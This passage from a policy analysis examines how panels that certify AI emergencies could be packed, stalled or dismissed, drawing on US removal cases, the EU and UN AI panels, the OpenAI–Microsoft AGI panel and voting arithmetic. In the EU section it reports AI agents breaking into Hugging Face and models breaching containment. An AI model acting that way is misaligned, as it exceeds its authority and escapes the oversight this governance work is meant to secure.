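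*Braidwood* also complicated the vaccine lawsuit. ACIP's recommendations bind insurers under the same part of the Affordable Care Act, and Woodward and Zorn recount that Murphy asked both sides whether the decision had taken ACIP out of FACA. The societies said it had not, because a recommendation triggers coverage only when the CDC's director adopts it. Both sides eventually agreed that FACA applies, so Murphy did not have to decide. At the appeal hearing, the societies named the Vaccines for Children list as a possible exception, since ACIP's vote on that list needs no one's approval. Winning that point could hurt them later, because it would make the committee appear to have more power of its own and so less like an advisory body.

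Congress could also once protect a powerful panel by making it an independent commission whose members the President could dismiss only for listed reasons, such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency. President Trump had fired two of its Democratic members without claiming they had done anything wrong. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the President must be able to dismiss at will people who exercise the President's power, and the Court overruled what was left of a 1935 decision that had allowed the protection.

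Roberts argued that presidential control makes agencies accountable to voters. Voters who dislike what an agency does need to know whom to blame, and they can only blame the President if he controls it. He added that agencies independent of the President tend to fall under the influence of Congress instead, so they are still subject to politics. The three dissenters answered that Congress had created dozens of agencies on the older understanding and had considered their independence essential. Roberts's argument is weaker for a panel that judges secret evidence, because voters who can't see the evidence can't easily tell whether a President replaced members for doing their job badly or to get rid of an inconvenient finding.

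An older case casts doubt on whether a panel that only certifies a fact is safe from the *Slaughter* ruling, even though such a panel, unlike the FTC, does not make rules, punish companies or file lawsuits. A 1985 budget law had the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, report how far the deficit exceeded a target and what cuts would follow, and the President then had to make exactly those cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that this was executive work, because the Comptroller General had to interpret the law and judge the facts that determined how it applied. Because Congress could remove him, he could not be given that work. A panel that decided whether evidence met the legal definition of an AI emergency, and so obliged the President to act, would be doing much the same job.

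The *Slaughter* ruling leaves some room for protecting members from dismissal. The Supreme Court said that some bodies have no executive power, and cited an earlier contrast between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that assist Congress. A panel that investigated AI incidents and reported to Congress might therefore be allowed protected members, but its reports would not bind anyone. The Court also left room for the Federal Reserve because it resembles the first national banks, but an AI panel has no similar historical predecessor. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court let Congress protect an inferior officer with limited duties. Lawyers for a panel with one narrow task would probably cite that case, although the reasoning in *Slaughter* makes it a less reliable precedent.

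| How the finding takes effect | Example | Legal limits on choosing members | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official may ignore it | National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee | FACA | None by default |
| An official has to adopt it | ACIP, for insurance coverage | FACA, as both sides in the lawsuit agree | None |
| It applies unless an official blocks it | Preventive Services Task Force | Rules on appointing officers; Congress exempted it from FACA | None, after *Braidwood* |
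| It binds even the President | A possible AI panel | Rules on appointing officers, and probably not FACA | Probably unconstitutional, after *Slaughter* |

A legislator who tries to give a panel both binding power and protection from dismissal could end up with the worst combination, a binding panel whose members the President can dismiss at will. When the Supreme Court finds a removal protection unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that clause and leaves the rest of the law in place. The panel would then be just as valuable to control, and controlling it would be easy. To prevent this, Congress could write into the law that the panel loses its binding power if its members lose their protection.

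Where members are still protected from dismissal, the protection can at least delay their removal. On the day of the *Slaughter* decision, the Court also ruled on Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, for cause. It held that the administration had failed to let her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Requiring the government to state a reason and hear a reply might keep an AI panel together for a few weeks, which could cover most of an emergency.

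### How long the courts took

Even successful challenges took months.

| Action challenged | Time until a court ruled against it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| CDC's childhood vaccine schedule, January 2026 | 70 days | The government did not appeal |
| Firing of FTC members, March 2025 | About 4 months | The Supreme Court suspended the ruling after 67 days and reversed it in June 2026 |
| Climate Working Group's report, July 2025 | About 6 months | The report had already supported a proposed repeal |
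| Replacement of ACIP's members, June 2025 | About 9 months | The appeal was still undecided 8 months later |
| EPA's ban on grant holders, October 2017 | About 27 months | The EPA dropped the ban, but the appointees stayed |

The FTC case shows that an early court win may do little to help a fired member. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two fired members, obtained a court order on July 17, 2025, that should have let her keep working. The Supreme Court suspended the order on September 22 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025). She lost the case for good more than 15 months after her dismissal.

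Some of the delay in the ACIP case came from the medical societies, which did not ask for emergency relief until January 26, 2026. Murphy ruled 49 days later, two days before the committee was due to meet. A well-prepared challenger might get a ruling against an AI panel as quickly, but 49 days is still longer than a six-week emergency. Murphy had also already dealt with many of the government's objections during months of argument before the request.

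Judges can issue a temporary order within days if someone asks urgently and the facts are clear, but the facts in a membership challenge often won't be. Murphy needed the members' biographies, the charter, the balance plan and statements from people who knew how the CDC used to pick candidates. If a panel kept its members or its selection process secret, an outsider might not learn enough in six weeks to write the complaint.

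Even a quick court order suspending a panel's new members can leave the panel unable to act. Murphy's order did this to ACIP, which was tolerable for vaccines, at least for a while. But if an official packs an AI panel to prevent a declaration of emergency, and a court suspends the new members after a week, the panel can't meet to declare one, so the official still gets the result they wanted. If the official had packed the panel to obtain a declaration, the suspension would block it.

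Standing rules probably favor developers as well. If a packed panel were about to declare an emergency, the developer whose system faced a shutdown could easily answer Barron's question about who is hurt. If the panel were packed to deny an emergency, the people at risk might be everyone a malfunctioning system could affect, each facing a small and uncertain chance of harm. Under Murphy's theory, some of them could still sue because Congress meant affected groups to have a voice on the panel. If the First Circuit rejects that theory, people worried about a panel packed in a company's favor might lack standing, even though the company could often challenge a panel packed against it.

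## AI panels that exist or were planned, and how each could be restaffed

No AI panel can yet oblige a government to act by certifying an emergency. The European Union's scientific panel comes closest. It can send regulators a formal warning about a dangerous model, but they may close the warning without acting. In 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a panel whose finding would have had automatic effects, though only on a contract between the two companies, and they seem to have dropped it six months later. The United Nations panel and the US government's advisory bodies can only advise.

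| Body | Who appoints | Term | Who can dismiss | What a finding triggers | Who controls the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Two years, renewable | The Commission, for listed reasons | The Commission may investigate or restrict a model | The Commission's AI Office |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Three years | No procedure in the founding resolution | Nothing | Nobody; it reviews existing research |
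| OpenAI's board in 2023 | The directors | Not published | The directors | Microsoft loses rights to later technology | OpenAI |
| OpenAI–Microsoft panel (dropped) | Not published | Not published | Not published | Payments to Microsoft end, with some of its rights | Mostly OpenAI |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | Commerce secretary | Up to the secretary by default | Commerce secretary, at will by default | Nothing | Agencies and companies that choose to share it |
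| Proposed US ethics commission | President, congressional leaders and committees | Commission ends in 2032 | Unclear | Nothing | Agencies and witnesses |

### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act created this panel to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, selects the experts, who may not take instructions from anyone. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced all 60 appointments on June 1. Most of the experts work at universities. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned publicly about the technology's dangers, and several people whose organizations test new models for dangerous abilities.

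The European Commission's list of members includes one to three nationals of every EU country and 11 people from outside the EU and its close partners Norway and Iceland. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, says national governments insisted on these quotas when the Commission needed their approval for the panel's rules. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the job. One advantage of the quotas is that an official who wanted a panel with a single outlook would have to find willing and qualified people in about 30 countries.

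The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on these models. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue one when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is capable enough for the act's stricter rules to apply. This low standard of proof suits an emergency because the panel doesn't have to wait until it is sure.

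The voting rule is more demanding. The European Commission's detailed rules for the panel, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), require a majority of all members for an alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, and an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. If the panel used this for alerts, absences would help an alert pass. But the panel can adopt its rules of procedure only with the agreement of its secretariat, which the Commission provides.

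Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide what to do. It can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or close the alert. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert. The AI Office can also delay by asking for more details, since the alert does not count as complete until they arrive.

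Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, without an alert from the panel. The designation gives the developer extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The Commission would therefore gain little legally by replacing the panel's members, because it could already restrict a model whatever the panel thought, or close an alert if it wanted to leave the model alone.

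The Commission might gain more politically. Closing a warning from 31 experts would look terrible if the model later caused a disaster, so a Commission that preferred to do nothing would rather not receive the warning. A Commission that wanted to act might value an alert as support if the developer sued, much as EPA Administrators have valued CASAC's agreement.

#### Who sees the evidence

The Commission has much control over what the panel sees. Only a rapporteur, the member the secretariat appoints to lead a task, can request a developer's documents, and a third of the panel (20 people) must back the request. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office weighs the request against the developer's trade secrets and may refuse it.

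If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, usually two, may read the documents. An alert needs 31 votes, so about 28 would have to come from members who had not seen the main evidence. Those members would be relying on three colleagues the Commission had picked after consulting the panel's chair.

Members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but they can't request documents until the secretariat appoints a rapporteur. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so this work would be unpaid. It can also take a member off a task if it hires that person to evaluate a model and decides that the two jobs conflict. Each rule has a sensible purpose, such as protecting trade secrets or preventing conflicts of interest, but together they would let an unfriendly Commission make an alert very hard to prepare, even if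 it dismissed nobody.

The AI Office itself depends on information from developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including safety test results.

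#### Dismissal during a term

Members have close to for-cause protection during their terms, which is more than ACIP's members or the EPA's advisers had. The regulation lets the Commission dismiss experts who lose their independence from AI developers, fail to declare an interest, hand their responsibilities to somebody else or breach confidentiality.

Some of the grounds for dismissal are vague, though. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) adds that the Commission may dismiss members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively" to the panel's discussions, a ground that does not appear in the regulation. That ground could cover a seriously ill member, but an official could also use it against one who misses meetings or quarrels with the secretariat. A dismissed member could argue in the EU's courts that a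 call for applications cannot add to the regulation, but cases there often take more than a year.

The Commission also has room for judgment in applying the independence rule, which bars experts from having a contract with an AI developer that "could affect" their independence. People who test unreleased models usually need an agreement with the developer to get access, and Zenner wanted independent testers like these on the panel. If the Commission read the rule strictly, it could remove many of the members who know most about dangerous models, much as Pruitt's ban on grant holders removed experienced scientists from the EPA's boards.

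Breach of confidentiality could be the most useful ground for dismissing a member in an emergency. If the AI Office closed an alert and a member objected in public, the member might have to reveal something from a developer's documents to explain the objection. The Commission could then dismiss that member for a real breach of the rules.

The Commission fills a vacancy from a reserve list of people who met the criteria in the original call but did not get a seat. It can issue a new call "where necessary". Because of the list, an official cannot easily bring in a newly found loyalist halfway through a term. But the list also makes replacement much faster, because suitable candidates are already waiting. Zenner reports hundreds of applicants, so the list could be long, and the Commission could probably find some people on it who shared its view.

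#### When all 60 terms end together

If the two years run from the day of the announcement, every member's term will end around June 1, 2028. The Commission may then renew all, some or none of the members, and the regulation does not require it to explain its choice. It will not need to dismiss anyone, so the dismissal rules will not apply. Members who hope to stay will know this in advance. If the panel issued an alert in early 2028, the Commission would receive it while deciding whether to renew the members who had voted for it.

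The present Commission took office in December 2024 for five years, so it should choose both the first and second panels. A new Commission would normally not choose a full panel until mid-2030. A sudden change of outlook in 2028 is therefore less likely than at an American agency with a new head, but the commissioners' priorities may change. The Commission also promotes European AI companies, and developers could complain that a panel with so many safety researchers was alarmist.

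Late appointments are another risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission opened applications on June 16, 2025, and announced the members almost a year later. At that pace, it would have to open the next call by about June 2027 to avoid a gap. In the first call, it promised that members would stay until their terms end "or until replaced", which might keep the old panel working for a while. But the regulation itself mentions only the two-year limit, and the reserve list expires with the panel. If the seats were empty, the Commission could still act against a dangerous model, but nobody could send it an alert.

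The Commission could also make the next panel smaller. It decides the number of experts for each term after consulting a board of national representatives, and the regulation sets a maximum of 60 but no minimum. The national quotas would keep the number near 30 if every country had a suitable applicant. The Commission also writes new selection criteria for each call. In 2025 it asked for people who understood subjects including loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves, and it could leave those subjects out next time. Changing the regulation would be harder, because national governments take part in that decision.

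#### The panel's first test

The panel had been in place for about six weeks when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on October 9, almost three months after the break-in. The AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, less than a month after gaining the power to do so.

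The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, since the October meeting, the panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies must say how often their models breached containment, whether this affected the EU and what they have changed as a result. The Commission mentions no qualified alert in its account of the panel's November 23 meeting. An alert might have added little once the AI Office was asking questions. Still, three months is a long time for a body that is supposed to warn others, and the panel was new, with no hostile official obstructing it.

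### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against it. The American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN.

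The US government lost that vote and the panel went ahead, whereas a president or department head can dismiss an entire US advisory committee in a day. Sharing appointments among many governments makes it harder for any one of them to get its way. But the US was objecting mainly to the panel's existence, so we can't infer from the vote what would happen if a large group of countries opposed particular experts.

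The Secretary-General has more influence than any single country because he or she draws up the list that the Assembly votes on. António Guterres, who drew up the first list, leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor will prepare the next one for early 2029, when all 40 terms end.

Few officials would have much reason to interfere with the panel, which reviews existing research and writes one summary report a year. The resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel cannot demand a company's test results, and no government has to respond to its findings. An emergency would probably be over before the next report. Canada has proposed another international body, a Technology Stability Board for AI, and Uuk describes an open letter asking the EU to support it.

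### OpenAI's board and the panel that was to verify AGI

Companies can give an expert finding legal force by making contract terms depend on it. OpenAI and Microsoft did this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, held rights to its technology, but those rights would not extend to AGI. Until 2025, OpenAI's board alone decided whether the company had reached AGI.

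In November 2023 five of the six directors left OpenAI's board within five days. On November 17 four of them removed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the remaining directors resigned. By November 22 the company had agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive under a new three-member board, with Adam D'Angelo the only director kept from the old one.

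Nobody outside the board had the legal power to dismiss these directors, so a rule against dismissal wouldn't have protected them. They gave way because otherwise the company would have had hardly any staff. The dispute was not about AGI. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that a law firm's review had attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. But the change of directors affected who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft, which had the most to lose from such a declaration, had strengthened the employees' threat to leave by offering them jobs.

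On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it and Microsoft had agreed to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which were otherwise due to expire in 2030. Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products until 2032 whatever the panel found.

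OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a yes and Microsoft from a no. Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI partly offset its interest in a no. Very roughly, for every dollar of revenue sharing it lost, it would have kept 27 cents through that stake and been 73 cents worse off, and the payments were large.

OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would choose the experts, how long they would serve or who could dismiss them. Two companies with opposing interests can each pick one expert and have those two pick a third, as in many commercial arbitrations, so that neither company can restaff the panel alone. Either company can still stall by refusing to name anyone, unless the contract lets someone else choose. Stalling would have suited Microsoft, since OpenAI's payments to it continued until the panel confirmed AGI. OpenAI had a different advantage, because the panel could act only after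 OpenAI had declared AGI and most of the evidence was on OpenAI's computers.

The definition of AGI would have affected how much the choice of experts mattered. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a 2024 report by The Information that the companies had agreed OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A financial target like that leaves experts less room for opinion than the definition in the charter, so replacing them would achieve less. In February 2026 the companies said their definition had not changed, but did not say what it was.

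On April 27, 2026, OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, and The Verge both take this to mean the AGI clause no longer applies. The wording supports them, although the parts Willison quotes don't mention the panel. By fixing a date for the payments, the companies removed the main reason to influence the experts. Governments can't set a date in advance for an AI emergency, because nobody knows when one will start.

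### Bodies in the United States

The Commerce secretary appoints the members of the National AI Advisory Committee and by default can dismiss them at will. Restaffing it would be easy but would achieve little, because an official can ignore its advice.

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in essential services such as power and transport. Its 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Despite its unusually powerful members, the board lasted less than nine months, because the order that emptied the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025 also applied to it.

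In September 2026 several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for an external auditor and a board committee to oversee AI risks. An auditor might discover that a company had lost control of a model, but no law would require anyone to act on the finding. A company that hires its own auditor can also usually replace it. In October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and named its head. A head who serves at the President's pleasure could advise him to declare an emergency, but would be a poor check on a President who wanted to ignore one.

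Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 to create a commission of 17 experts on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. According to States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026), the President, congressional leaders and congressional committees would share the appointments. The commission would hold hearings, write reports and advise Congress, but it could not certify anything. It would have a budget of $2 million a year until it closed in 2032.

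Sharing the appointments should make this commission harder to restaff than one chosen by a single official. Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, warned that it might still turn out "fairly partisan" because one party then controlled the whole federal government. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Uuk, so a Republican president and Democratic congressional leaders would now choose the members.

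Congress might also be able to protect these members from dismissal, because the commission would only investigate and advise, and the *Slaughter* ruling may still allow protection for such bodies.

The bill's supporters disagree about whom to appoint. Vardit Ravitsky, who runs the Hastings Center for Bioethics, backs the commission but wants AI developers to take part, because the technology changes so quickly that outsiders may not understand it. The EU, by contrast, barred developers' employees from its panel. Ravitsky's approach would bring in people who know about problems before the public does, but some of them would work for the companies that would lose most if the commission raised an alarm.

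The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless lawmakers pass it first. Cruz chairs the committee considering it and will lose that post when Democrats take over the Senate, so he and Warnock would have to start again with a new chair.

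## Appointment, term and voting rules, with worked numbers

An official's ability to control a panel depends on how many seats that takes and how soon they open. The numbers below are for a hypothetical panel of 15 experts who vote on whether an AI emergency exists. A member is "captured" if they will vote as the official wants whatever the evidence shows. Real appointees are less dependable, as the EPA's Science Advisory Board showed during the first Trump administration, so the numbers overstate how much each appointment helps the official.

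### Staggered terms

Suppose a panel has 15 members who serve staggered five-year terms, so three seats open each year. An official who begins with no allies and fills every vacancy with a captured member has three captured members after the first annual round, six after the second and nine after the third. A majority is eight votes, so the official gains control only at the third round, two to three years after taking office. By the end of a four-year term, the official has filled 12 seats.

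An official who inherits allies on the panel gets a majority sooner. If five of the 15 members already side with the official, one in each year's group, each round of appointments replaces two opponents. The official then has seven allies after the first round and nine, a majority, after the second. An early resignation also helps, but less so where the replacement serves only the rest of the departing member's term, as is often the rule. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission has this rule under *42 USC 1395b6*.

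Longer terms slow restaffing but can leave a panel's knowledge out of date. On a 15-member panel with 15-year terms and one vacancy a year, an official would need eight rounds of appointments to name a majority, but some members would have joined more than a decade earlier, a very long time in AI. Three-year terms keep the panel's knowledge more current but open five seats a year, enough for a majority at the second round. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, is close to this, with 17 members on three-year terms and five or six terms expiring each year.

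At-will removal eliminates the delay created by staggered terms, however long the terms are. The National Science Board oversees the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research. Its members serve six-year terms, and the president chooses eight of them every two years, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Fires All 24 Members of National Science Foundation's Governing Body*. Under that schedule, a president with no allies on the board would need two rounds of appointments to appoint a majority. On April 24, 2026, the White House dismissed all 22 sitting members by email.

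The board was due to meet on May 5, and members said they had been about to release a report on how the US was losing scientific ground to China, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. The timing looks suspicious, but the dismissed members also suggested other motives, such as a wish to stop them from lobbying Congress over the foundation's budget. Trump had reappointed one of them, the biologist Roger Beachy, in 2020. Only Congress can abolish the board, but the President was still able to dismiss all its members.

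### How many votes a certification should need

Let n be the number of members and q the number of votes needed to certify an emergency (in the earlier formula for when replacement is worthwhile, q was a probability). An official needs q captured seats to force a certification, or n − q + 1 to block one, which leaves the other members one vote short. The table shows both numbers for the panel of 15, and the annual round at which an official who starts with no allies would reach each.

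| Votes needed to certify | Captured seats to force it | Round | Captured seats to block it | Round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | Third | 8 | Third |
| 10 | 10 | Fourth | 6 | Second |
| 12 | 12 | Fourth | 4 | Second |

A supermajority requirement guards against false alarms but makes it easier to suppress a certification. If the requirement rises from eight votes to 12, an official needs a year longer to force a certification but can block one a year sooner, with half as many captured seats.

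These figures assume that every other member votes against the official. In practice, honest members disagree with one another, so an official can often get the desired result with fewer seats. Suppose each honest member judges the situation correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| Votes needed to certify | Real emergency, no captured members: chance of certifying | Real emergency, four captured to deny it: chance of certifying | No emergency, four captured to declare one: chance of a false alarm |
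|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6% | 84% | 16% |
| 10 | 94% | 32% | 1% |
| 12 | 65% | 0% | Under 0.1% |

With a threshold of 10, an official needs six captured seats to be certain of blocking a certification, but four are usually enough. Under the 12-vote rule, even an honest panel would miss about a third of real emergencies. Real members would see the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figures for an honest panel would be lower than 99.6%. The table still shows that, under a supermajority rule, the risk of missing a real emergency rises steeply once a few seats are captured.

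The right threshold depends on what a finding triggers. While the EU was drafting its scientific panel's rules, the Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) argued that a qualified majority was too high a bar for an alert, since an alert does not automatically lead to action against a model. The final rules require only a simple majority of all members. A mistaken finding that shut down a widely used system would do more damage than a mistaken alert, which is a reason to require more votes. Legislators could also set two thresholds, with eight votes for a freeze of a few days and 10 for anything longer. Four captured members could then still prevent most long shutdowns, but they would have much more trouble preventing the initial freeze.

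### Dividing the appointments

If one official names all 15 members, that official can restaff the panel alone. If five authorities name three members each, two of them control only six seats, so three must act together to get a majority. If certification requires 10 votes, four authorities must act together to force it, but two can block it.

Dividing appointments among five authorities works best when they decide independently. If each has a 30% chance of wanting to suppress a finding, the chance that at least three want to suppress it is about 16%. But if three of them belong to one party and always act together, the chance is 30%, the same as with a single appointing official.

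This problem is easy to create by accident. For example, the five authorities might be the President and the four party leaders in Congress, two from each chamber. Each party has two of the four leaders, so the President's party would always have three of the five authorities and could name nine members, even when the other party controls Congress. If a scientific academy replaced the President, each party would name six members and neither could reach eight alone.

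The same arithmetic applied to an earlier AI body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in the defense authorization law for 2019 to study the technology's military uses. It also had 15 members. Congress appointed 12 of them and the secretaries of defense and commerce appointed the other three, according to HSToday. Republican committee leaders in Congress named six members, according to the commission's roster, and President Trump's cabinet secretaries named three. One party's officials therefore filled nine of the 15 seats, even though 14 different people made the appointments.

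That did not make the commission a Republican panel. A Republican congressman chose its chairman, Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive and long-time supporter of Democratic candidates. The commission only gave advice, so nobody had much reason to pick members for their votes. Party leaders would probably consider votes more carefully when choosing members for a panel that could shut down an AI system.

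The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Charter* comes closer to a design that neither party can capture alone. Four congressional leaders, two from each party, each name three members, who must have expertise in national security and US-China relations. Each party therefore names six of the 12 members, whoever wins the election. An even split suits a commission that writes an annual report, because members can negotiate over the wording. On a certifying panel, a party-line vote would end six to six and the certification would fail, so either party could block a finding.

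Staggered terms and divided appointments reinforce each other. A party that controls three of the five authorities can eventually fill nine seats on the invented panel. With those seats spread evenly over the five years, at most two open at once, so the party reaches eight in the fourth round at the earliest. It would also have to keep control of all three authorities until then.

Some laws try to avoid party politics by having a neutral official appoint the members. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, appoints every member of MedPAC. A 10-member commission recommends at least three candidates for Comptroller General to the President, and the term is 15 years. The last Comptroller General, Gene Dodaro, took office in 2010 after a year-long bipartisan search and a unanimous Senate confirmation.

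In November 2026 the White House sought to fill the post without the commission's usual search, nominating Eric Ueland, deputy director of the White House budget office. GAO has repeatedly found that office's spending freezes unlawful. "I'm not here as a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody," Ueland told senators, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*. On December 1 a Senate committee voted eight to seven, along party lines, to send his nomination to the full Senate.

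Dodaro and another former Comptroller General, Dave Walker, say the law requires the commission to draw up the list. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'* reported that James Lankford, a Republican senator who supports Ueland, thought the White House had "followed the letter of the law" but was less sure it had followed the spirit. In a letter quoted in FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, 540 former GAO employees warned that a party that saw the agency's leadership as partisan could easily dismiss even strong evidence.

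The fight over GAO is about much more than MedPAC, but it shows the weakness of relying on a neutral appointer. If the Comptroller General chose the hypothetical panel, he or she would make 45 appointments over a 15-year term, enough to fill every seat three times, so an official who could install a sympathetic Comptroller General would not need to interfere with the panel directly.

Scientific academies are harder for a government to take over, but in American law they usually suggest names and a politician chooses. The Commerce secretary need only "seek and give consideration to" suggestions from the National Academies and many other groups when choosing the National AI Advisory Committee, according to the statute on govinfo. The President, however, must use a list submitted by the National Academy of Sciences to choose members of the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, which checks the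 Energy Department's work on radioactive waste. The American Nuclear Society's *Independent nuclear waste board members asked to resign* adds that nominees must qualify solely on their professional record and eminence in their field.

The list limits whom a president can appoint to the nuclear waste board, but it did not protect members from dismissal. The Trump administration dismissed seven of the eight remaining members in July 2025, as the American Nuclear Society's *Trump expels all but one member of nuclear waste oversight board* reported. An academy's list for an AI panel would make it harder to pack the panel with people who would declare an emergency, but it would do little to stop an official who wanted no finding from dismissing the members.

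### Drawing members by lot

With random selection, no one makes the final choice. California uses it for the commission that draws its electoral districts. Under the California Government Code's *Citizens Redistricting Commission Selection Process* (2021), any registered voter can apply, and the State Auditor removes people with conflicts of interest. Three auditors drawn by lot then choose the 60 best-qualified applicants, 20 from each of the two largest parties and 20 from neither.

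Each of four legislative leaders may then strike up to two names from every group of 20. The auditor draws eight commissioners at random from the remaining names, and those eight choose six more. At least five of the eight must approve the six, including two members of each large party and one member of neither.

Suppose the invented panel drew its 15 members at random from a similar pool of 60, in which 20 people were captured. The panel would include five of them on average, and the chance of it including at least eight, a majority, would be about 5.9%. That chance rises to 22% with 25 captured people in the pool and to 50% with 30. The official would then try to influence who is in the pool.

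A supermajority rule weakens the protection considerably. Under a 10-vote rule, six captured members can block a certification, and if the pool contains 20 captured people, a draw would include at least six of them 37% of the time. Under a 12-vote rule, four can block it, and a draw from the same pool would include at least four 83% of the time.

An official could influence the pool through the eligibility rules, the screening or the strikes. In 2010 California's legislative leaders struck 24 of the 60 names before the draw, according to the State of California's *Citizens Redistricting Commission (CRC)*. In the invented pool, an official who controlled all 24 strikes could remove only people who were not captured. That would leave 20 captured people among 36 and raise the chance of a captured majority from 5.9% to 71%. California divides the strikes among the majority and minority leaders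 of both chambers, so each party can remove the other's favorites.

The law would also have to forbid officials from dismissing a panel and drawing another. Even with only 20 captured people in the pool, an official who could draw five panels would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one with a captured majority.

A lottery can also produce an unbalanced panel. If 10 of the 60 were computer security specialists, about 4% of draws would include none of them. California's method of drawing from separate groups would fix this for fields of expertise. Balancing opinions would be harder, because there is no equivalent of party registration for how worried people are about AI.

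The timing is more promising because, although California's selection takes about a year, nearly all of that goes into building the pool, and the draw takes minutes. A government could screen 60 experts in advance, obtain their security clearances, and draw the panel only when a possible emergency arose. Officials would not know beforehand which experts would vote, and could not choose members after seeing the case. But the government would have to clear and train four times as many people, most of whom would never serve.

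### Written qualifications

Written qualifications make replacements harder to find. Suppose 2,000 people could plausibly call themselves AI experts and 10% of them share the official's views. The official then has 200 candidates. If the law requires recent experience of testing advanced models and only 100 people have it, the same 10% leaves 10 candidates for the eight seats that make a majority, and some of them will decline.

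The wording of expertise requirements has to be specific. The EPA filled the physician's seat on its clean air committee with an ophthalmologist. For the EU panel, the Future of Life Institute proposed naming the fields that members must cover, including model testing, safety engineering and cybersecurity, and ensuring that enough members could evaluate advanced models. A law could go further and reserve seats for each field.

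A short list of qualified people also limits officials who want a good panel. A strict conflict-of-interest rule might leave hardly anyone, since many qualified people have worked for a developer. The list will also become outdated quickly. A law written in 2020 would probably not have mentioned AI agents, and Congress might take years to amend it.

### Waiting periods

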